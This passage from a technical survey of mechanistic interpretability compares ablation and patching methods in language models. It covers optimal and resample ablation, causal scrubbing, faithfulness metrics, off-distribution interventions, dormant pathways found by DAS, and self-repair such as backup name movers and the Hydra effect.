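In the both-needed network, the optimal constant is $a = 1$, which turns $\max(0,\ a+b-1)$ into $b$ and gives the right output on every input. The gap is therefore zero, although $a$ has single necessity under zero ablation. By Li and Janson's reasoning, the whole zero-ablation gap of 0.5 is spoofing. One could equally say that the constant replaces the component's contribution on the inputs that need it, and that $b$ prevents the constant from causing errors on the others.

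Only zero ablation tells the two networks apart in this table, and there is a simple reason. The networks are mirror images, because

$$\max(0,\ a+b-1) = 1 - \min\big(1,\ (1-a)+(1-b)\big).$$

Exchanging 0 and 1 throughout turns either toy network into the other. Mean, resample and optimal ablation treat the two values alike, so they must give both networks the same score when the inputs are equally common. Zero ablation gives them different scores because it treats 0 as the absence of the component. We can stipulate this in a toy network, but we need to justify it in a transformer.

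Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation "may elicit mechanisms that were not previously used", but they think this is unlikely for complex tasks because keeping many dormant mechanisms would waste a network's capacity. However, the both-needed network has no dormant mechanism. Having two active components that carry the same information is enough to hide the dependence.

A small optimal gap is therefore evidence that the network can do without the component's information about the input, but only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the component. A large optimal gap is harder to dismiss, because no constant replaces the component well, or at least none that the search found. Even then, some of the gap may be spoofing, because, as Li and Janson note, a component that always conveys something definite may have no value that expresses uncertainty.

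The same question arises when an experimenter tests a whole circuit by ablating everything outside it. Li and Janson treated GPT-2 small as a graph with 32,491 connections and looked for small sets of connections that preserve the model's behaviour on IOI. The best circuits with 1,000 connections had a gap 32% lower under optimal ablation than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. They take this as evidence that small circuits explain more of the behaviour than researchers had thought.

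Training fits the replacement constants to the task, so some of the recovered performance may come from the constants themselves. In GPT-2 small, giving every head and MLP layer its own constant takes about 18,000 numbers. Li and Janson had a similar worry that a separate constant for each connection might add to the network's computing capacity, so they used one per component.

Better evidence that the older measures exaggerate comes from comparing automated searches with circuits that other researchers had found by careful manual analysis, for IOI and for a task about choosing a later year. Under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, the automated searches found circuits with fewer connections and gaps 70–85% lower than those of the manual circuits. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size improved on the manual ones by only 29% and 42%. If the manual circuits contain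 roughly the right parts, the scores under optimal ablation are more believable.

### Causal scrubbing

Resampling can also test a complete explanation of a behaviour. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* described a procedure that makes every replacement an explanation permits, all in the same run.

The explanation has to match parts of the network to the steps of a simpler computation. In one example, a network takes three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second, and D checks whether either test succeeded. Under this hypothesis, component C and the third number don't matter.

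If this is right, we should be able to swap A's activation between any two inputs that give the same result on its test. On the input (5, 6, 7), for example, we can give A the activation it has on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. C can take its activation from any input. The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. At each step it picks a random input that agrees with the current one on the value the step is supposed to compute, and then does the same for whatever feeds into that step. If the hypothesis is correct, the network's average loss should barely change.

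Redwood Research chose resampling because they think "this component doesn't matter" usually means that the component's activation carries no information relevant to the task, not that the network would work equally well with the component deleted. Zero ablation is closer to a test of the second meaning. Resampling keeps the component's usual range of values and breaks only their connection to the current input.

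Researchers must still choose whether to sample the unimportant activations from one example or from separate ones, and the either-suffices network shows that this choice can matter. Redwood Research takes all the unimportant inputs to a given step from one random example. Otherwise the result would depend on details such as whether the researcher had treated an attention layer as one part or as twelve.

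They first tried the method on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. On their scale, 100% is the normal loss and 0% is the loss with the correct answers shuffled. A hypothesis about which heads matter and how two of them work scored 88%. A more detailed hypothesis covering all three important heads scored 72%.

They also tested the standard account of induction heads, which says that the heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever came after it will come next. In a two-layer model, this account recovered only 35% of the performance. That rose to 86% when the researchers let the heads compare three tokens instead of one and allowed information to flow along several more routes. A simple ablation would have shown that the induction heads mattered, but not what the account left out.

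Passing the test does not show that a hypothesis is correct, partly because the procedure can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. In both toy networks, $a$ and $b$ always agree, so a hypothesis that mislabels $a$ as a detector for whatever $b$ detects would permit the same swaps as the correct one.

Errors can also cancel. GPT-2 small has heads that lower the correct name's logit on IOI prompts. If a hypothesis wrongly omits those heads along with some helpful ones, scrambling both sets may leave the average loss unchanged. Comparing outputs input by input would reveal some of these cases.

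A vague hypothesis passes causal scrubbing easily because it permits few swaps. The hypothesis that a block of layers "computes the answer somehow", for example, permits almost none. A comment on *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* suggests treating the method as a way to compute a prediction of the hypothesis. A correct prediction supports the hypothesis, but other hypotheses may make the same prediction.

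Intermediate scores are hard to interpret too. Some months after the original post, one of the researchers wrote in its discussion that they did not know what scores such as 20% or 50% meant. An explanation with such a score might be mostly right with small omissions, or it might have missed the main mechanism. Buck Shlegeris, a member of the team, eventually described the project's main contribution as negative results about interpretability.

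 The team gave up interpretability research a few months after those results.

### Scores that move with the method

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how well it reproduces the full network's behaviour when they ablate everything else. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much this score depends on the kind of ablation. They reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method.

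Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit kept 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. They ablated whole heads at particular token positions, replacing each head's output with its average over prompts with three unrelated names. The score fell when Miller and colleagues used activations from individual prompts of that kind instead of averages, and also when they ablated at every token position. When they ablated the connections outside the circuit rather than the heads, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full network did.

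Even with the method fixed, the score varied widely between prompts. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore average 87% while matching the network on few individual prompts.

Another case shows spoofing in a trained model. The language model Pythia 2.8B can name the sport that a famous athlete plays, and earlier researchers had proposed a circuit for this. Mean ablation of the whole network gave about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing among the three possible sports. Replacing the activations with those for an athlete from a different sport gave 0%, because they supplied evidence for a wrong answer. The proposed circuit also scored 0% under this replacement, but it scored far higher under mean ablation. Miller and colleagues did not fault the earlier researchers for this,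 because they had wanted to find where the model recalls the fact and had not claimed that their circuit was complete.

One clear example is a tiny transformer that was compiled from a program rather than trained, so its algorithm is known. At each position, it outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, supplies only the position of each token. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling leaves this information intact, and the connection looks unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the information, and the network fails.

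Earlier researchers defined the correct circuit by zero ablation but tested three search algorithms that relied on resampling, and the algorithms appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues also used resampling to define the correct circuit, and had all three algorithms search over connections, each algorithm recovered the circuit perfectly.

Miller and colleagues conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". They recommend zero ablation for a circuit that includes whatever makes GPT-2 small produce a name at all, and mean ablation for a circuit that picks the right name, given that a name comes next. Once researchers have said which of these they want to explain, they have a reason to choose one replacement over another.

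### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly uses counterfactual or mean ablation, but researchers have not agreed on a standard. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark for methods that find circuits, with four tasks and a fixed counterfactual for every input. They prefer counterfactuals because each component then takes only values that it would really have on some input. Mean and optimal ablation appear as baselines. The benchmark scores a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ by

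$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything ablated. The replacement value enters this formula twice, since it affects both the circuit's performance and the zero point of the scale.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) also uses counterfactual ablation, and its results show that a circuit's score can carry over poorly to another method. Under mean ablation, its circuits for completing Python documentation scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while one in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. Sensitivity seemed to grow with the number of connections ablated, so small circuits, which leave more connections to ablate, would be the most sensitive.

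Mean ablation remains common for validating circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) applies it both outside and inside the circuit. Ablating everything outside a good circuit should preserve the behaviour, and ablating the circuit itself should do as much damage as ablating the whole model. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) computes a separate mean for each token position, using arithmetic problems that do not appear in the test.

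*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation. The researchers had first tried activation patching, which made good scores easier to get but led to circuits they found unsatisfying. They acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing, which early tests suggested would be much harder to meet.

Zero ablation is also still used, often alongside a second method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it as the main test of necessity, while calling zero an arbitrary value, and repeats the main experiments with mean ablation. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) uses mean ablation for its main experiments, repeats them with zero ablation, and finds that faithfulness varies more under zero ablation.

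Testing with a second ablation method can overturn a finding. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits had a small advantage on the band of inputs the researchers had extracted them from. The advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation ($p \le 0.028$), but in none under mean ablation. It disappeared under zero ablation, reversing in two models. The researchers concluded that the advantage came from the resampled activations, not from real specialisation.

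The choice of replacement can also change how components rank. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well single ablations pick out GPT-2 small's known backup heads, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zero ablation scored 0.603, resampling 0.691 and mean ablation 0.753.

Sometimes the choice of replacement makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that learns from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. The researchers ablated the attention heads they thought were responsible for this in three ways, using zeros, averages from ordinary addition, and values specific to each problem. Each time, the model gave the ordinary sum on every problem.

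## Activations the network never produces on its own

An ablation can put a network into a state that no ordinary input would produce, which researchers call off-distribution. This weakens the evidence from the ablation, because the network's response may have little to do with how it normally works.

### Odd values, odd combinations and odd later states

In the simplest case, an ablation sets a single activation to a value the network never produces. In the toy networks, $a$ is always 0 or 1, but ablation can replace it with its average of 0.5. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, mention patching experiments with much larger changes, which multiplied a feature's value by as much as 15.

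A combination of activations can be off-distribution even if each value is ordinary. If we set $b$ to zero on an input that shows the behaviour, the either-suffices network has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. Each value occurs on half of all inputs, but without ablation they never occur together, because $a$ and $b$ are always equal.

The change also affects later computations. The sum $a + b$, normally 0 or 2, is now 1. A later neuron computing $\max(0,\ a - b)$ would output 0 on every ordinary input but 1 in this state, so the layers after it would receive a signal they never received in training.

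Resampling prevents unusual individual values, but not unusual combinations of them. If $b$ takes its value from a random input, half the time it becomes 0 while $a$ stays at 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes the same risk for transformers, where an activation copied from one run may be incompatible with the context of the run it is copied into. Taking $a$ and $b$ from the same input keeps them consistent with each other, but in a larger network they may still conflict with the activations the experimenter did not change.

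Grant and colleagues proved that only an unusual network could guarantee that swapping activations between ordinary states always produces another ordinary state. In such a network, any combination of values that each occur in some ordinary state would itself have to be ordinary. The combination can be built by starting from an ordinary state that has the first value, copying in the second from an ordinary state that has it, then the third, and so on. Each swap produces an ordinary state, so the final combination must be ordinary too.

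Swapping is therefore safe only if every combination of ordinary values is also ordinary, which is false whenever components carry related information. For example, suppose the ordinary states fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, about 41% more than the radius.

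### Two wrong conclusions

A component can look necessary because the odd state disrupts later computation. Grant and colleagues give the example of a network that decides by the sign of

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac12 h_3 + \tfrac12 h_4.$$

On ordinary inputs $h_1 = h_2$, so they cancel and the decision depends on $h_3$ and $h_4$. Suppose the state is $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, which gives $y = 1$, and we replace $h_2$ with its value from the state $(3, 3, -1, -1)$. Then $y = 1 - 3 + 1 = -1$ and the decision flips.

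Under this replacement, $h_2$ has single necessity, but this doesn't show that the network normally bases its decision on $h_2$. Replacing $h_1$ and $h_2$ together, with values from the same input, would leave $y$ unchanged. Li and Janson would count the damage from replacing $h_2$ alone as spoofing. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

A hypothesis can also look confirmed because the odd state activates a pathway that the network does not normally use. Another of their examples is a classifier with three hidden units:

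$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

The network outputs A if its three units' activations sum to more than 0, and B otherwise. To change the output from B to A, we add the average activations for class A minus those for class B, a common technique called mean-difference patching.

| State | $(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4)$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Answer |
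|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A, first kind | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Ordinary A, second kind | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Ordinary B, first kind | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Ordinary B, second kind | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after patching | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after patching | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

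Both patches produce the intended answer, but the first works entirely through $u_3$, which is 0 on every ordinary input. Someone who looked only at the answers would think the first patch had reproduced the network's own way of recognising an A.

Grant and colleagues point out that the effect disappears if we move the patched state to the nearest mixture of ordinary A states. This check is less informative than it seems, because it also cancels the second patch, which worked through a unit that ordinary A inputs use. The nearest mixture to either patched state is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, the average of the two A states, and the network classifies that average as B.

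An intervention that seems harmless in every context tested can also change the behaviour in others. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, and a context variable $v$ to the classifier. After the first patch, the network still answers A when $v$ is below 0.75 but answers C when it is above. In an ordinary state, $v$ would have to exceed 1.25 to produce a C.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

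Researchers sometimes patch a single direction within a component's activation instead of the whole component, because a network may spread one piece of information over many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to find a direction along which copying the activation's value from one input to another changes the output as the researcher's hypothesis predicts.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch of this kind can succeed through a dormant pathway. In their simplest example, a network takes a number $x$, computes the hidden state $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x$. The input affects the output only through $h_3$. The first component, $h_1$, varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and $h_2$ is dormant because it is always 0, although changing it would change the output.

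Now patch from an input $x'$ into $x$ along the direction that weights $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. The hidden state becomes

$$\left(\frac{x + x'}{2},\ \frac{x' - x}{2},\ x\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad y = 2\cdot\frac{x' - x}{2} + x = x'.$$

The patch uses the variation in $h_1$ to switch on $h_2$, so the output is exactly what it would be if this direction stored the input.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. On IOI prompts, the model represents whether the repeated name came first or second. They used DAS to find a direction for this information in two places and measured how much patching reduced the logit difference. A reduction of more than 100% means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

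| What they patched | Neurons of MLP layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part is the part that does not affect the layer's output or, for the residual stream, the name movers. In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on this disconnected part, and replacing the whole layer's activation slightly helped the model. The researchers even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They therefore expect such directions in any MLP layer that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream.

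Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. Ordinary activations vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a direction that faithfully represents some information can also have a large disconnected part. They show that even $h_3$, the unit that carries the signal in the small network, fails the test, because patching along it has only 20% of its original effect once the disconnected part is removed.

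This calculation leaves the remaining part of the direction at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1. Patching along it then has the full effect, so $h_3$ passes the test. The misleading direction also passes, because in a network with one output, the remaining parts of all directions that affect the output differ only in length and sign. The test therefore cannot identify the misleading direction in this example, with or without rescaling. It is more informative for an MLP layer in GPT-2 small, whose output has 768 dimensions.

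Wu and colleagues also argue that the evidence from GPT-2 small is weak. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already addressed this objection, arguing that several components usually contribute to a signal and that three components with an effect this large would together change the answer.

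The objection is more serious for a second task, recalling facts. DAS learned each direction from a single pair of facts and was tested on the same pair, whereas the IOI test used new names and sentence templates. Wu and colleagues say that a direction learned from one pair may do nothing more general than return the other fact's answer.

The result for the whole MLP layer is the best reason not to claim that GPT-2 small normally uses this direction. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the layer might instead contain two real signals that cancel until the patch separates them. They consider this unlikely, because such signals would have to cancel almost exactly in many layers.

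### How far common interventions move a network

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common interventions move activations from their ordinary distribution:

- mean-difference patching in Llama-3-8B-Instruct;
- replacing activations in the same model with the reconstructions of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses an activation as a sum of a few features;
- a version of DAS in a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model.

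The main measure was the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. The baseline was the same distance between two sets of ordinary activations. All three interventions moved the activations further than this baseline, even though methods of this kind often change the output as intended.

They don't conclude that the three methods are invalid, because a departure may not affect anything that matters to the claim. The clearest harmless case is a change $v$ with $Wv = 0$, where $W$ is the next weight matrix, because then $W(h + v) = Wh$. A change is also harmless if later computation uses only the sign of an activation and the change preserves that sign. Swapping a high positive value for a low one may then produce a combination the network never produces on its own, but the output stays the same.

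Even these cases are harmless only for some claims. A change that does not affect the final output may still alter an intermediate layer, which would matter for claims about that layer.

As a partial remedy, they add a penalty to the training of DAS. For each intervention, they take ordinary inputs on which the variables in the hypothesis already have the intended values, and average their activations to get a target $h_{\text{CL}}$. If $\hat h$ is the activation after the intervention, the penalty is

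$$\tfrac12\|\hat h - h_{\text{CL}}\|^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat h,\ h_{\text{CL}}).$$

In the Llama-based model, a small penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without making the interventions less accurate. A version that penalises only the directions DAS identified as causal reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 on artificial data with ten classes. Directions trained this way also worked better on classes left out of training.

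Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty doesn't specifically target harmful departures. It also relies on averages of ordinary activations, and these averages are not always ordinary activations. In their three-unit example, the average of the two A states is a B state.

### Detecting the wrong mechanism

One safeguard is to measure how far each patched activation lies from ordinary ones and distrust the outliers. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) builds this check into a software library for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The library uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the average in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between dimensions. It labels a distant activation harmless if the patch has little effect and pernicious if the effect is large. But patching a component that the network really uses would also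 have a large effect, so this rule cannot show that a patch worked through the wrong mechanism.

In a real network, nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models, ranging from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes

$$\max(0,\ u \cdot x - t),$$

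where $x$ is the input to a later MLP layer, $u$ is a fixed direction, and the threshold $t$ is slightly higher than $u \cdot x$ ever gets on the benchmark's prompts. The unit is therefore silent until an intervention produces something unusual. If an intervention gives the intended answer with the planted pathways on but not with them off, it succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

Three of the four kinds of hidden pathway push individual neurons outside their usual ranges or switch on new ones. The fourth spreads its signal over 128 existing neurons and keeps each within its usual range, so only the combination of activations is unusual.

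Liu and Chen compared detectors on 1.4 million interventions, using tasks that included choosing a verb that agrees with its subject and choosing "he" or "she". Most existing detectors measure distance at the point of intervention. Their own detector reruns the network with each MLP neuron in later layers held within the range it has on ordinary inputs that lead to the same answer, and measures how much of the logit difference disappears.

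The scores below cover only interventions that produced the intended answer. Each score is the probability that a detector ranks a random success that used the wrong mechanism as more suspicious than a random one that used the right mechanism, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ranges span the four models and both tasks.

| Detector | Neurons leave their usual ranges | Only the combination is odd |
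|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest ordinary activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby ordinary activations | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Keeping later neurons in range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after moving each later layer towards ordinary combinations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The first two distances often did worse than chance, meaning successes that used the wrong mechanism tended to be closer to ordinary activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can alter the decision after a small change, while the network's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

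The scores in the middle column are high partly by construction, because holding neurons in range nearly switches off the pathway. Liu and Chen treat these cases as a sanity check and the odd combinations as the real test. No detector was reliably better than chance on those combinations for the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

DAS readily found the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when those pathways pushed neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes got most of their logit difference from the pathways. In GPT-2 small, a training penalty on unusual later activations reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%.

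In the original models, standard interventions rarely depended on neurons leaving their usual ranges. At most 0.8% of successes did in any model and task, except with a restricted form of DAS in Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement were suspicious. But when pathways had been planted in the models, the same check caught at most 2.6% of the cases in which each neuron stayed within its usual range and only the combination was unusual. Standard interventions could therefore often rely on such combinations without anyone noticing.

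### Effects that depend on the rest of the network

An odd combination matters only if the effect of one component depends on the state of the others. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, by Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), measures this dependence. Let $Y(c, r)$ be the output when a component has its normal value $c$ and the rest of the network receives its normal input $r$, and let $c'$ and $r'$ be their values under a counterfactual prompt. The interaction is

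$$\text{INT} = [\,Y(c, r) - Y(c', r)\,] - [\,Y(c, r') - Y(c', r')\,].$$

The first bracket is the effect of replacing the component in the normal run, and the second is the effect of restoring it in the counterfactual run. If we treat $b$ as the rest of the network, the effects for $a$ are 0 and 1 in the either-suffices network, so the interaction is −1. In the both-needed network they are 1 and 0, so the interaction is +1.

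Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that, if the later computation is smooth,

$$|\text{INT}| \le \|c - c'\| \times \|r - r'\| \times K,$$

where $r$ and $r'$ now stand for what the rest of the network contributes to the residual stream, and $K$ is the greatest curvature of the later computation between the four states. If that computation is linear, there is no interaction at any distance. When they moved six GPT-2 small heads gradually from their normal to their counterfactual outputs, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

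Replacing and restoring a component agree most closely when the two prompts are similar. The two methods ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically on a verb-agreement task in which the prompts differed by one word (a rank correlation of 0.996). On IOI, the correlation was 0.919 when the counterfactual swapped the two names, but only 0.509 when it used unrelated names. Restoring head 9.9, a name mover, raised the logit difference by 2.58, while replacing it in the normal run lowered the difference by only 0.29.

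However, very similar prompts keep the network closer to ordinary states partly by leaving some of the mechanism unchanged. The circuit's four induction heads, for example, help detect the repeated name, and a prompt with the names swapped still repeats a name. With swapped names, all four heads would drop out of the top 26, because their contribution is almost entirely interaction.

The effect of ablating a group of heads can change sign depending on what else is ablated. Ablating the 118 heads outside the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated.

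A large interaction is not in itself an error, since the both-needed network works by interaction. Measuring it requires states in which components vary separately, and ablating one component at a time may not reach enough of them. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, explain why. Suppose component A feeds component B, with activations related by $b = ma + k$. Patching A lets B recompute, so the state stays on that line. Patching B leaves A at its normal value $a_0$. An extra term in the output of the form

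$$\lambda(a - a_0)(b - ma - k)$$

is zero in both cases, so no single patch can detect it. Patching A and B together can.

Such hidden terms may be small in practice. Kadu and colleagues altered an S-inhibition head in GPT-2 small and checked whether this changed how much a name mover head, with its own output held constant, affected the prediction. The median change was just 2.62% of the name mover's usual effect. They call this result exploratory, partly because a comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

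### Partial scaling, random masks and gradients

Partial scaling usually keeps a network closer to ordinary states than full removal does. By the bound above, a smaller change also limits the possible interaction. But a small change can still produce an unusual combination of activations. If $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and we multiply only $b$ by 0.9, the neuron that computes $\max(0,\ a - b)$ goes from 0 to 0.1, and a sensitive later layer might respond.

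Scaling factors above 1 are riskier. Liu and Chen applied DAS directions from the unmodified models at up to four times their normal strength. In 39–63% of the resulting successes on the pronoun task in the two Pythia models, most of the logit difference came from planted pathways that push neurons out of range.

Random masks are much more likely to produce such activations, because they change many components independently. Suppose $n$ components are always all 0 or all 1, and on an input where they are all 1 we keep or remove each with probability 1/2. Of the $2^n$ possible masks, only the one that keeps every component and the one that removes every component give a combination the network produces on its own. Those two are half of the masks for two components, but only one in 512 for ten. If the mask's factors can take any value between 0 and 1, almost every draw gives a combination the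 network never produces.

Changing several components at once can put the network in states it never reaches on its own, but it can also reveal interactions that single ablations miss. Random masking averages the effect over these states, while a worst-case search looks for the most damaging one.

Gradient attribution is the method least exposed to this problem, since it calculates the slope in a state the network reached by itself. At $a = b = 1$, the slope with respect to $a$ is 0 in the either-suffices network and 1 in the both-needed network. The slopes differ because they depend on neighbouring states, where $a$ has changed slightly and $b$ hasn't. Calculating a gradient can't activate a pathway that opens only after a larger change, but the gradient also can't predict the effect of removing a component when the removal opens such a pathway.

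### When off-distribution behaviour matters

Wu and colleagues regard effects like the dormant pathway as facts about how networks work that interpretability methods should be able to discover. The toy networks partly support this view, because only an off-distribution state reveals that one network can lose $a$ and the other can't. That difference is what a claim about necessity is supposed to describe.

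Activations that are off-distribution in the original network may become routine once someone changes it. If engineers permanently delete an attention head to reduce the compute a model needs, the model will always run without that head. They need to know the total damage, including any caused by the unusual activations, whether or not the head's normal role explains it. They should test the deletion they intend to make, since resampling the head's output would measure the effect of a different change.

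If changing a direction controls the output through an unusual pathway, that is an objection to the claim that the network normally uses that direction. Liu and Chen accept that it may not be an objection to the narrower claim that changing the direction is enough to control the output.

Makelov and colleagues studied ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing one MLP weight matrix. They found that intervening on a single direction can closely imitate ROME's edits in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. As with their dormant pathway, the intervention had almost no effect without the direction's disconnected part. They concede that this is not a fault in an editing method, because an edit is supposed to alter the model. But a successful edit is not evidence that the layer already stored the fact.

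## Redundant components and components that compensate

When a network still works after a component is removed, other components may be performing the same function. If they already performed it in the intact network, this is redundancy. If they start performing it, or contribute more to it, because of the removal, this is compensation, which many researchers call self-repair. The removed component is not individually necessary in either case. With compensation, however, it may have produced the whole output by itself before its removal, which redundancy rules out.

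### Telling the two apart

The either-suffices network is redundant. When $a = b = 1$, $b$ is already enough to produce the full output, and removing $a$ doesn't change $b$. A network with $y = a + b$ compensates if it computes $b$ as $1 - a$. When $a = 1$, $b$ is 0 and the output is 1. If we remove $a$, $b$ rises to 1 and the output stays at 1.

| | Either-suffices | $y = a + b$, with $b = 1 - a$ |
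|---|---|---|
| Value of $b$ in the intact network | 1 | 0 |
| Value of $b$ after removing $a$ | 1 | 1 |
| Drop in output on removing $a$ | 0 | 0 |
| Drop on removing $b$ | 0 | 0 |
| Drop on removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Drop on removing $a$ with $b$ held at its intact value | 0 | 1 |

Ordinary ablation gives the same results for both networks, even if we try every combination of removals. The direct effect differs between them. Removing $a$ from the compensating network while holding $b$ at 0 lowers the output by 1.

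This kind of redundancy depends on the output being capped, as it is at 1 in the either-suffices network. Contributions to a transformer's logits roughly add up, with no cap. If two heads each add 2 to the right name's logit, removing one lowers the logit difference by 2, but the network still picks the right name. The heads are therefore redundant if we score the choice of name, but not if we score the logit difference.

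A large direct effect with no total effect can also come from what McGrath and colleagues call erasure, in which a later component cancels an earlier one. In their toy example $y = x - x$, the first term gives $x$ a direct effect on the output, but the second term cancels it, so the output is 0 with or without $x$.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues came across compensation in 2022 while checking that their IOI circuit hadn't missed any heads. They knocked out all three name movers in GPT-2 small at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they searched again for heads that act directly on the logits, they found new ones in the name movers' place. They selected the eight strongest and called them backup name movers.

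Before the knockout, four of these eight already behaved much like name movers. Two attended to both names equally and copied both, one favoured the repeated name, and one seemed to copy the subject of the clause. At least some of the backups were therefore already active, and some of what they did was closer to redundancy than to compensation.

Wang and colleagues guessed that training with dropout had made GPT-2 robust to missing parts. But McGrath and colleagues later found compensation in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout. Compensation therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

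Their test used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays. They resample-ablated one layer at a time and measured every later layer's direct effect on the model's top answer before and after each ablation. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 promoted the answer more strongly, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

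To measure the whole response to ablating layer $l$, they added up the changes in later layers:

$$\text{compensation} = \sum_{j \text{ after } l} \big(\text{DE}'_j - \text{DE}_j\big),$$

where $\text{DE}_j$ is layer $j$'s direct contribution to the answer's logit in the intact run and $\text{DE}'_j$ is its contribution after the ablation. In the middle of the network, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. It was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the ablated layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in the response.

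At that layer, however, almost none of the response came from other attention layers taking over. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted it was ablated. Attention layers taking over, as the Hydra image suggests, accounted for more of the response at earlier layers.

Rushing and Nanda asked whether compensation also occurs for single heads and on ordinary text, rather than for whole layers on one narrow task. They resample-ablated individual heads in several model families, using up to a million tokens of the kind of text the models were trained on. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect.

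Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair on average, but it was imperfect, so removing them usually still did some damage. The amount of self-repair also varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. The rest of the network might compensate for almost none of the head's contribution on one token and for more than all of it on another, so that the ablation improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single, simple explanation.

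They argue that circuit searches can partly tolerate underestimates of a component's importance. A few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate rarely makes an important one look unimportant. The risk is greater for components of borderline importance, and on narrow tasks where compensation is complete.

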